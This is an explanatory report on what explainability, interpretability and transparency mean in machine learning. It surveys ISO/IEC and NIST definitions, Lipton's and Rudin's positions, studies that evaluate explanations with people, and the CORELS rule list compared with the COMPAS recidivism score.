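# Explainability and interpretability in machine learning: what the words mean, and whether the demand for them is too abstract

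## Learned models and the words used for understanding them

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer works out a rule from examples, instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Practitioners call this rule a model. Banks use models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of disease. Many models are so large that nobody, including their makers, can say in ordinary terms how they get from input to output. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the research field that developed in response to this problem. People in the field, and many outside it, ask that models be transparent, interpretable or explainable, but they disagree about what these words require.

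They also want different things from an explanation. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a common framework for XAI methods, gives the example of an applicant turned down by an automated credit-scoring system. The applicant may want to know why, whether the refusal was fair, and what would have to change to get a different decision. A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

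### Models, training and accuracy

A model takes in features, which are measurable properties of whatever the prediction is about, such as an applicant's income or number of missed payments. In a joint specification on explainability, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) point out that the algorithm never refers back to the person or event the features describe. Anything the features omit plays no part in the result.

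Take a lender with a very small model (the numbers are invented):

score = 10 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 8 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant who earns 30,000 and has missed two payments scores 10 + 15 − 16 = 9, so the lender refuses the loan. The numbers 10, 0.5 and −8 are the model's parameters. A training algorithm, not anyone at the lender, set them by using records of past loans, called the training data. It adjusted the three numbers until the scores separated borrowers who repaid from borrowers who defaulted about as well as a formula of this form can.

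The lender tests the rule on loans that were not used in training, called the test data. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, so 870 correct out of 1,000 is 87%. The test loans have to be separate because a flexible enough model can match its training records almost perfectly, including their accidental patterns, and then do badly on other loans. The ISO/IEC (2020) guidelines on testing AI systems list this problem as overfitting.

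Accuracy alone can mislead. If 950 of those 1,000 borrowers repaid, a rule that approves everybody is 95% accurate but useless, so practitioners also count how many defaulters a model catches and how many borrowers it wrongly flags. Testing a model on loans from boom years also doesn't show how well it will work in a recession. But a lender can make all these measurements, and establish that a model is right 87% of the time, without knowing how it works. Anyone who also asks for an explanation has to say what it adds.

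The formula above is a linear model. Each feature has one weight that applies to every applicant, so one more missed payment always subtracts 8 points. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment and, if so, whether their income is above 50,000. The answers lead down a branch to a verdict. If the tree is small, anyone can read that branch as the reason for the verdict, but most readers couldn't follow a tree with ten thousand branches.

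A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit computes something like

h = g(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where the x's are the numbers coming in, the w's and b are parameters, and g is a nonlinear function (a common choice turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest alone). The result goes on to units in the next layer. A single unit is hardly more than the lender's formula with a kink in it. With thousands of units feeding one another, though, the effect of a missed payment depends on everything else about the applicant, and no one weight stands for it. The usual training method works backwards from the error at the output and corrects the weights layer by layer.

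*Clarifying Model Transparency* (Raj, 2025) illustrates the problem with a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small grey images. People design the layout of such a network, but it may have millions of parameters. An engineer can print out every one of them, but the printout is not a description of how the network tells a 3 from an 8.

### Two kinds of black box

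People call a model a black box when they cannot follow its working. This can happen for two separate reasons, and the 2025 ISO/IEC specification has an entry for each, with "black box" as a permitted synonym for both. Outsiders can obtain only the outputs of a *closed box*. An *opaque box* lacks what ISO/IEC call intrinsic interpretability, meaning that even someone with full access would not find its decision process in an intelligible form. ISO/IEC add that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible.

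If the lender treats its three-number formula as a trade secret, the applicant can't see it, but the lender understands it fully. A neural network is opaque because of its complexity, even when its developer publishes all the weights, and a secret neural network has both problems. It matters whether someone is complaining about secrecy or complexity, because the remedies are largely unrelated. Publishing a model makes it no less complex, and a simpler model doesn't help an applicant if the lender refuses to show it.

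Writers often don't distinguish between the two. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), for instance, describes a black box as having visible inputs and outputs, with a mapping between them that is "unknown or excessively complex". The paper also points out that whether a model is the opposite, a glass box, depends on the audience. A model can be clear to its developers but not to the doctors who use it, or clear to the doctors but not to their patients.

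### How people use the words

The 2020 ISO/IEC testing guidelines define interpretability as the "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works" and explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result". Interpretability therefore concerns the technology in general, while explainability concerns a single result. The guidelines define transparency separately, in terms of access to the algorithm and the data. By these definitions, a neural network with published weights and data is highly transparent but barely interpretable.

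The 2020 guidelines are a technical report, which surveys the state of the art and is not binding, and the standards bodies have not kept to its distinction between explainability and interpretability. The guidelines came from their subcommittee on software engineering, and the 2025 specification came from their subcommittee on artificial intelligence. Members of the artificial intelligence subcommittee concede that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency". They use explainability as a broad term for whatever enables a given audience to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour, and they mention that some circles call the same thing interpretability. The meaning of transparency has also shifted from access to communication. A system is now transparent if appropriate information about it reaches the people concerned.

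NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the two words in nearly the opposite way. Explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability concerns what its output means, given the system's purpose. So a developer who describes how a model's layers work has documented its interpretability by the 2020 ISO/IEC definitions and its explainability by NIST's.

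For the thinking behind this, NIST refers readers to *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021). Its example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. Drawing on experimental psychology, Broniatowski argues that people form both kinds of mental representation at once, and that the detailed kind mostly suits technical staff, who have the background to debug a system with it. Even if one dislikes the labels, the two are different, since a driver could easily have either without the other.

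Researchers also disagree about which property brings the other with it. Zhong finds three positions in the literature:

- Interpretability comes first. A model whose internal mechanism is transparent can explain its outputs by default.
- Explainability comes first. An explainable model is interpretable by default, but some interpretable models yield no valid explanation.
- The two words mean the same, a usage Zhong associates with surveys and applied work.

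Zhong chose the papers to illustrate a range of views and warns that the selection cannot show how common each view is. Raj is a clear example of the first view, holding that an interpretable model is by nature explainable but an explainable model need not be interpretable. Most of the apparent conflict with the second view arises because Raj sets a lower standard for calling a model explainable. For Raj, it is enough that some method can produce an account of a single prediction, such as a map of the pixels that made the network read an image as a 7, and a method can produce such a map even for a network nobody understands. Those who hold the second view also require the explanation to be correct, often in a causal sense, and a person may be able to read a model's rules without having such an explanation.

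Practitioners don't agree on the terms either. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language-processing systems, ten in industry and five at universities, between December 2023 and September 2024. Seven of the 15 said that "explainability" and "interpretability" are interchangeable. When asked for definitions, however, ten tied explainability to a model's output, regardless of what happens inside the model, and ten tied interpretability to its inner workings. At least two people who called the words interchangeable must therefore have given explainability the narrower meaning. The participants from industry were somewhat more consistent than the academics. The sample is small and comes from one part of the field (the team wrote to 94 experts to get it), so percentages would not be very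 reliable. Still, the interviews suggest that many specialists, when asked for definitions, make a distinction close to the one ISO/IEC drew in 2020, even if they don't observe it in conversation.

Few research papers on explainability formally define what an explanation is supposed to achieve. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method and only 11% contained such a definition. About a fifth emphasised theory, but closer inspection showed that the theory usually dealt with something peripheral. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the 11% figure is rough, but a more accurate count is unlikely to turn it into a majority.

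Zachary Lipton and Cynthia Rudin have done much to shape the argument about these words. Lipton holds that interpretability is several different properties under one name. Rudin uses "interpretable" for models designed so that people can read them, and "explainable" for cases where a second model is used to explain a black box. Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues make much the same distinction. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a neural network do what, counts as explainability under this distinction, despite its name.

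### The usage from here on

These words have many definitions, so from here on this report uses one for each. Interpretability means how far people can understand how a model works. Explainability means how far someone can tell them why the model gave a particular output, whether or not they understand the whole model. These definitions are close to the 2020 ISO/IEC pair and to what most of the interviewees said. A model is transparent if people can inspect and understand how it works, and opaque if they can't. This is stricter than the 2020 definition of transparency, which required only access. Where an author uses one of these words differently, the difference is noted.

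The lender's formula, with its three numbers, is an *inherently interpretable model* because its makers restricted its form from the start so that users can read it. If the lender replaces it with a neural network and then uses a separate method to explain the network's decisions, the result is a *post-hoc explanation*. This may be a *feature attribution*, which assigns each input a contribution to the output, for example by attributing most of a refusal to the missed payments. It may also be a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. Simple arithmetic on the old formula shows that the applicant above would have been approved with an income of 52,000 or with no missed payments, but finding such a change for a neural network requires a search.

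A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. *Fidelity*, sometimes called faithfulness, is how closely the explanation matches what the model computes. A *causal explanation* describes the process that produced an output, while a *justification* gives reasons why the output, or the rule behind it, is correct or acceptable. The lender may be able to justify a refusal completely by pointing to two missed payments and a published policy, even if the network reacted to the applicant's postcode. Under ISO/IEC's 2025 definition, a justification has to be sufficient for the decision but carries no assumption about what affected the system when it made that decision.

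If everyone adopted these meanings, some disputes would end, such as the one over whether explainable models are automatically interpretable. The lender would still have to decide whether to keep the network or go back to the formula, and would want to know how many more bad loans it would make with the formula. The refused applicant might still doubt that an account produced after the fact is worth having. It is still an open question how much of the disagreement over explainability would remain if everyone agreed on the definitions.

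## The view that interpretability is several different properties

Researchers often claimed that a model was interpretable without saying what they meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) suggested that either everyone agreed on the meaning but nobody had written it down, or the word had no settled meaning and many of the claims only looked scientific. After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that people were using one word for several distinct ideas. Some concern how a model works and others concern what people can say about its outputs afterwards, so interpretability, as Lipton uses the word, includes explainability.

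### Why people ask for more than accuracy

Someone who knows a model's accuracy and still wants an interpretation must want something that accuracy doesn't measure. Lipton attributes this to a mismatch between the goal of training, usually just good prediction, and what people want when they use the model. An employer who uses an algorithm to choose staff wants productive hires but also ethical and legal choices, and nobody knows how to turn ethics into a number for a training algorithm to maximise. Lipton finds five such aims in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

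Trust is the vaguest of these properties. If it means confidence that the model predicts well, good test results should be enough, and interpretability adds nothing. But a police force might trust a model to forecast crime accurately and still not trust it to account for racial bias in its training data, or for the effect of sending ever more officers to the same neighbourhoods. Trust can also mean being willing to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control makes things no worse if the model fails only where people fail too, but someone should keep watching it if it fails on cases that people find easy.

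Scientists often hope to learn about causes from a model. A simple regression may show a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, but it is trained only to find associations, and an unobserved factor could always cause both. Interpreting the model can suggest a hypothesis, which scientists still need to test with an experiment.

Transferability is whether a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. In the records, these patients had died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed such treatment would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients' risk low. Credit scores have a similar weakness because applicants respond to how they are scored. Asking for a higher credit limit can improve an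 applicant's debt ratio but not their ability to repay.

When a person makes the final decision, the model's purpose is to inform them, and an output alone may do this badly. Lipton gives the example of a doctoral student who asks where to submit a paper and is told only the name of a conference. The advice may be right, but the student can't combine it with anything they already know. A diagnostic model could help a doctor more by pointing to similar past cases, even if it revealed nothing about how it works.

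Lipton raised fairness because courts were already using models to predict reoffending, and high accuracy gives little assurance that such predictions don't discriminate by race. He also observed that new European Union rules seemed to require that people be able to contest automated decisions. To make that possible, an explanation has to make claims that could turn out to be false, and there has to be a way to change the decision if they do. Similar past cases might satisfy the doctor, but they would be little use to a defendant who thinks a risk score is based on a mistake.

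### Three kinds of transparency and four kinds of explanation

Lipton separates three ways a model can be transparent. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take in the whole of it at once and work through every calculation, from the inputs to the output, in a reasonable time. The lender's three-number formula easily qualifies. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective and might vary by several orders of magnitude. A decision tree may have thousands of branches while any one applicant passes through only ten questions, so a person could work through a single case without being able to take in the whole tree.

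A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a question in a decision tree might pick out patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and the −8 in the lender's formula is the penalty for a missed payment. A formula with anonymous inputs is not decomposable, even if it is short. Lipton warns against taking weights at face value even when the inputs are clear. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

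*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training method. For linear models, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data, which is reassuring to a lender that retrains its model automatically every month. In 2016, no one could guarantee this for the methods used to train neural networks, although those methods clearly worked. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

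People can explain their decisions, but the process by which they decide may be separate from the process by which they explain. Lipton treats post-hoc explanations of models similarly and describes four kinds. The first is a verbal explanation, which a second model can learn to produce. In one such system, the second model learned from explanations given by human game players, so its explanations could be plausible without describing what the first model did. The second kind is visualisation, which shows what a network has learned. When researchers altered pictures to strengthen the response of chosen units in one image classifier, dog faces appeared throughout the pictures, probably because the training images included so many animals. The third kind is a local explanation, which covers a single input. It is usually a saliency map, which marks the pixels where a change would most affect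 the output, but moving one pixel may produce a very different map. Finally, a system can list the examples that the model represents as most similar to the current input, much as doctors cite case studies.

All four can be useful, and they let the developer keep the accurate model. Lipton warns that a developer who adjusts explanations until users like them may end up with ones that are convincing but wrong. University admissions offices have done something like this when talk of "leadership" or "originality" disguised racial discrimination.

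### When a linear model is harder to follow than a network

Lipton used these distinctions to argue against the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. The supporting case comes from Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*. They trained models on records of 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles, to recognise 128 diagnoses from 13 measurements such as heart rate, blood glucose and temperature. Staff check some of these every hour and others about once a day, so the hourly record has many gaps. The gaps are informative, and for several diseases the choice of tests predicted the diagnosis as well as the results did.

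A linear model can make only limited use of the fact that a measurement is missing. Suppose a missing heart rate is recorded as 0, and the model has a weight w for heart rate and a weight θ for a marker that equals 1 when the heart rate is missing. A missing reading then always adds θ to the score, just as a real reading of θ/w would. The model can therefore learn only one substitute value for all patients. A recurrent neural network processes the record hour by hour and carries information forward, so it can treat a missing reading differently in different patients, such as one who has gone for a walk and one who is in an emergency.

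To help the linear model, the team built features by hand. They divided each stay into three periods. For each period and for the whole stay, they computed 12 summaries of each of the 13 measurements (the mean, the slope and so on) and 8 descriptions of its gaps, which makes 4 × 20 × 13 = 1,040 inputs. They scored the models by AUC, here the chance that a model ranks a diagnosis some patient had above one that some patient didn't have. The new features raised the AUC of logistic regression, a linear model that converts its score into a probability, from 0.824 to 0.847. The recurrent network reached 0.873 using only the hourly readings and gap markers.

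A person computing the probability of one diagnosis by hand would have to multiply each of 1,040 inputs by its weight and add up the results. At ten seconds per multiplication, this takes nearly three hours, not counting the time to calculate the slopes and percentiles beforehand. A small neural network with 13 inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 × 3 + 3 = 42 weights, so the same person could do its multiplications in about seven minutes. By Lipton's definition, the small network is more simulatable.

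But the hospital network was also too large for anyone to run by hand, since it had two layers of 128 memory cells and repeated its calculations for every hour of the stay. The study better supports Lipton's other claim, that linear models often have to give up decomposability to come close to a network's performance. A nurse would recognise all the measurements fed to the network, whereas one input to the linear model is the standard deviation of a string of ones and zeros recording whether anyone measured the child's blood glucose. This comparison slightly favours the network, because decomposability is supposed to cover parameters and calculations as well as inputs, and a weight inside a memory cell has no obvious meaning.

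*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people can run models themselves. The researchers recruited 1,000 participants online and gave them worksheets for working through the arithmetic of small models with two to five inputs. Each participant worked out an output, then said what it would be after a small change to one input, this time without a worksheet. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. The table gives the share of correct answers among the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried.

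| Model | Output for the original input | Output after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% |

On the original input, the gap between logistic regression and the network is too small to show that either is easier to run. After a small change to the input, people did no better than chance with the network but still beat chance with logistic regression. So people could run the network, at least some of the time, without being able to say how it would respond to a different input. This supports Lipton's view that "interpretability" covers more than one property. It also suggests that working through a procedure is weaker evidence of understanding than the definition of simulatability implies. Participants consistently failed with the largest networks in the experiment, which required more than 100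 operations, but Slack and colleagues had no other models of that size for comparison.

### Incomplete problems and how to test explanations

Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to specify a definition, and anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its purpose and show that the explanation achieves it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, worked out what showing this would involve. They define interpretability broadly, as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", and begin by asking when it is needed.

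Often nobody needs an explanation. A system that sorts letters by postal code needs none because its mistakes do little harm. Aircraft collision avoidance needs none because engineers have studied and tested it thoroughly, even though it isn't perfect. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need arises when the formal statement of a problem is *incomplete*, which is different from being uncertain. Radar may give an uncertain position for a missile, but engineers can calculate the uncertainty and allow for it. Likewise, the lender can measure how often its model is wrong about repayment. But if the lender hasn't written down everything it means by fair lending, it can't measure how often the model is unfair.

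Doshi-Velez and Kim's cases of incompleteness, in which a problem hasn't been fully specified, overlap with Lipton's aims. A scientist can't specify in advance what would count as new knowledge. Engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will take the drugs. Two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict in ways nobody has fully worked out. An explanation is one way to make the effects of an incomplete specification visible, so that a person can judge them.

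On this account, the need for explanation shrinks as people formalise more of what they want. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves observe that research on fairness and privacy flourished once it had formal definitions, without needing interpretability. The account also relies on the explanation actually exposing the gap, which is something to test. They propose three levels of testing:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation uses real people and the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and the experimenter counts their errors. Explanations written by people serve as a baseline.
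- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses people, often not experts, and a simplified task. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output.
- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people. A formal property, such as the number of inputs a model uses, stands in for the quality of the explanation. This is cheap, but it makes most sense after experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

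The levels are useful only if results at one predict results at the next, and Doshi-Velez and Kim left open whether they do. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the method's measured performance on the task in each cell. Researchers could use the table to work out what makes tasks alike, but they would have to run a separate experiment to fill each cell.

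Later experiments have found the links between levels to be weak. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the link between an explanation's formal properties and its usefulness to people. They showed 200 participants graphs with highlighting that was meant to mark the regions a simulated AI had relied on, and varied how closely it matched the regions actually used. Participants predicted the AI's decisions less well when the match was 70% than when it was perfect, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Raising a method's fidelity from 55% to 70% might therefore make no difference to its users.

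In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from simplified tasks carry over to actual decisions. When participants had to guess what a simulated AI would decide about the fat content of a meal, 62% preferred explanations that showed similar meals. When other participants had to judge the fat content themselves, with the AI's advice, 63% preferred explanations that listed ingredients. Yet when the advice was wrong in this second task, people who saw similar meals got the answer right 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw ingredients. The researchers think the guessing task forced participants to study the explanations, which people making their own decisions can skip.

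Testing explanations on the real task doesn't automatically settle whether they help, either. An earlier experiment with three professional fraud analysts had found that explanations improved their accuracy. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested the same analysts again under more realistic conditions. Fraud now made up 15% of the transactions, as it did in the business, instead of an artificial 50%. The analysts could pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and the scoring weighted mistakes by the money at stake. The team found no evidence that explanations helped the analysts more than the model's risk score alone. With so few analysts, the study can't show that explanations never help, but the earlier favourable result clearly depended on the set-up.

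Most researchers never test explanations at the levels that involve people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search and could confirm a human study in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. They must have missed some, because they looked for such studies only in papers whose titles or abstracts used terms like "user evaluation". The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives a better figure for leading machine-learning conferences, where 11% of explainability papers included user studies and 56% claimed to test fidelity.

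### Choosing among the parts

Splitting the word up makes claims testable. It is hard to see what would refute "this model is interpretable", but anyone can check whether most people can compute a model's output in ten minutes. However, the split doesn't give a reason to want one property over another. Lipton lists aims and properties, with only a few hints about which property serves which aim. Suppose someone at the lender fears that the model discriminates. A proof that training converges doesn't help. Running the model by hand confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that postcode is standing in for race. Decomposability helps more, because someone can at least ask why each input is included. The lender has to work out for itself which property serves this purpose, and do the same for every other purpose.

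People seem to choose explanation methods by convenience. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used them. Just over half had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a problem for 44%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, would like methods to work more like diagnostic tests, each validated for a narrow and well-defined use. This accepts that dividing interpretability into several properties still leaves people to choose among them. That is an improvement, because experiments can show whether a method suits a use but not what a word ought to mean.

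*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) holds that a universal mathematical definition of interpretability is possible. It proposes to derive the properties discussed in the literature from a few formal principles about symmetries, which are changes that leave some aspect of a system the same. So far it mostly outlines how the derivations might go. If they succeed, they will show that the properties are related, but the lender will still have to decide which ones it needs.

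Lipton's categories are still in use, though not always with their original meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares interpretable models, sorting them by Lipton's three kinds of transparency and limiting the depth of decision trees to make them simulatable. But it uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the process from input to output is open to scrutiny, whereas Lipton meant that people understand the training method. New schemes also differ in how they define the terms. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler say that interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns whether scientists can connect that structure to what they know about the physical world. They conclude that a model must be at least partly interpretable to be explainable.

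*What Kind of Claims Are Transparency, Explainability, and Interpretability?* (Ringer 2026), a taxonomy for AI in health care, classifies the kind of claim a person makes with each word rather than offering new definitions. Calling a system transparent is a structural claim about what people can inspect. Calling it explainable is a relational claim that it conveys understanding to a particular class of observer. Calling it interpretable is a functional claim that a person with ordinary limits could in principle follow the procedure and arrive at the same output. This last sense is close to Lipton's simulatability, so it covers only one of the ideas that Lipton found under the word "interpretability".

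Ringer's example is a hospital system that uses machine learning to identify patients who are getting worse. If its makers call it transparent, the hospital can ask to see the code, the weights and the data. If they call it explainable, the hospital should ask who is supposed to understand the explanations, and would need a study with those people, because no formal score can show that a nurse understood an alert. If they call it interpretable, someone has to try working through the calculation themselves. "Reasonable" time is again hard to define, since a doctor with enough patience and a calculator could in principle follow almost any procedure. The hospital should choose which claim to insist on based on the problem it wants to prevent. Inspecting the data may reveal that the system learned from the wrong patients, but a nurse deciding whether to wake a doctor needs an explanation she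 can use.

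## The view that important decisions need models people can read

Lipton left each organisation to work out which property serves its purpose. Rudin (2018) is more definite about decisions that can deprive people of their liberty or harm their health. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that people who build models for such decisions should restrict the models' form so that others can read them, and should stop relying on separate methods to explain models that nobody can read.

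### A model that is its own explanation

Rudin calls a model interpretable if its makers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone, or so that it respects what experts know about the subject. Explainable machine learning, in Rudin's usage, keeps the black box and trains a second model to reproduce most of its behaviour. With the three-number formula, the lender can show the refused applicant the whole calculation. If the lender switches to a neural network, it might learn from a second model that the network tends to refuse people with missed payments, but this trend may not be the reason for this applicant's refusal. Rudin would rather call it a summary of predictions than an explanation. Rudin also argues that no second model can match the network everywhere, because the lender would then not need the network.

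The second model also gives engineers more to check when something goes wrong, since either model could be at fault. Nor does it help much when someone has to combine the output with facts that aren't in the database. For example, a judge may know that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests. A judge who can see how many points a risk score gives for age and past offences can more easily decide how much weight the new fact deserves. With a black box, the judge has to guess, and may not know whether the score already takes the fact into account.

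Rudin doesn't think a single definition of interpretability can work for every field. For tables of meaningful features, a short model is usually a good choice, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Elsewhere the right constraint might be a law of physics, or a requirement that predicted risk never falls as a certain measurement rises. For photographs, a model that uses only a few pixels would make no sense. Rudin's example is a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture, such as the head or throat, with parts of pictures it was trained on. It chooses the species by adding up the weighted similarities. Rudin accepts that these models vary widely in how easy they are to read, from fully transparent to lightly constrained.

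Rudin agrees with Lipton that "interpretability" has no single meaning, but disagrees about what to do about it. Rudin wants specialists in each field to say what a readable model would look like there, and wants developers to build that constraint into training. This takes expertise and computing time, which Rudin considers a small burden compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a court or a hospital.

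### Trading errors against length

For models made of if-then rules, Rudin turns the demand for readability into a formula. The training algorithm should

minimise (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

where size is the number of rules in a list, or the number of end points in a decision tree. The number λ (lambda) is the price of one more rule. Suppose λ = 0.01 and a list of three rules gets 34% of the training cases wrong. Its total is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule that brings the errors down to 33.5% makes the total 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375, which is worse, so the algorithm leaves it out. If the fourth rule brings them down to 32%, the total is 0.36 and the rule stays. A further rule must therefore cut the error by at least one percentage point, or 60 cases in a training set of 6,000. Nothing in the data determines λ. Someone has to decide how much accuracy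 a shorter list is worth.

Finding the best list is difficult because there are so many possible lists. Older methods for building trees, such as CART from 1984, choose the best next question, then the next, and never revise earlier choices. Rudin complains that such methods may use 200 conditions where five would have been just as accurate. When such a method produces a poor model, nobody can tell whether it missed a good small model or none exists. This matters to Rudin's case because a developer who says that readable models weren't accurate enough may only have searched badly.

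Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best list and proves that it is the best. For one set of criminal records, they gave it about 122 possible conditions, which can form nearly 25 billion different lists of five rules. CORELS avoids checking them all by calculating the lowest total an unfinished list could reach. Suppose the best complete list so far has a total of 0.37. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 36% of all cases, its total can't be below 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, so CORELS discards every list that begins with those two rules. According to Rudin, the search on these records took less than a minute. The proof covers only the training data, the chosen λ and lists made from the conditions supplied, so a better model of some other kind could still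 exist.

Finding the best tree is harder than finding the best list, because there are many more trees at a given depth. No known method is fast in every case, and researchers are still trying to handle larger problems. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) tries to shrink the problem by cutting down the features and training cases, and *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) adds candidate pieces of a tree to the calculation only as they are needed. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) looks for the smallest tree that makes exactly the same predictions as a finished tree for every possible input. This is also hard in general, but recent solvers can do it for small trees.

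*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists every tree, up to a fixed depth, whose total is within a set margin of the best, instead of finding a single best tree. If the best total is 0.36 and the margin is 5%, the list includes trees with totals up to 0.378. Rudin welcomes having many trees because an expert can pick the one that makes most sense. But the refused applicant might have got the loan under another tree that is just as accurate. The applicant can read the lender's tree to see why it led to a refusal, but not why the lender chose that tree.

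### A three-rule list and a secret score

Rudin's best-known example comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is a risk score that courts and parole boards in the United States use to estimate whether someone will offend again. A company called Northpointe, now equivant, sells it and keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores and criminal records of thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, and CORELS produced this list from the data:

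1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Angelino and colleagues compared lists like this one with COMPAS on 6,907 records, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest.

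| | COMPAS | CORELS list |
|---|---|---|
| Information collected | Up to 137 items | Age, sex, prior offences |
| Who can see the calculation | The company and, by its account, the agencies that use the score | Anyone |
| Result | A score from 1 to 10 | Arrest or no arrest |
| Wrong predictions | 34.0% | 33.5% |

The error rates are averages over ten rounds. In each round, CORELS learned from nine tenths of the records, and the team tested both methods on the rest. The lists differed slightly from round to round, and in most of them the second rule covered only ages 21 and 22. Half a percentage point is three or four people out of the 690 or so in each test, so the two methods are equally accurate for practical purposes. Neither is very accurate. About 46% of these people were arrested again, so always predicting "no arrest" would be wrong about 46% of the time.

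This comparison calls for caution. CORELS was trained on Broward County records and tested on others from the same county, while COMPAS was designed for use in many places. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also reports an important problem in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data, so the exact error rates may be off. But the general result isn't unusual. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) found that a simple linear model could match COMPAS's accuracy, and so could people with little or no experience of criminal justice. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that nobody had tested the simple model on outside data, and added that equal accuracy only confirmed that COMPAS works. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Rudin's complaint that the secrecy brings no gain in accuracy.

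COMPAS is also an awkward example because it may not be complex. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that it is a fairly simple weighted sum. Rudin acknowledges that it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. In ISO/IEC's terms, it is a closed box but possibly not an opaque one. Beating it is therefore better evidence that models don't need to be secret than that they don't need to be complex. The CORELS lists were also as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and this finding is more relevant to complexity. It leaves open whether the same holds for other kinds of data.

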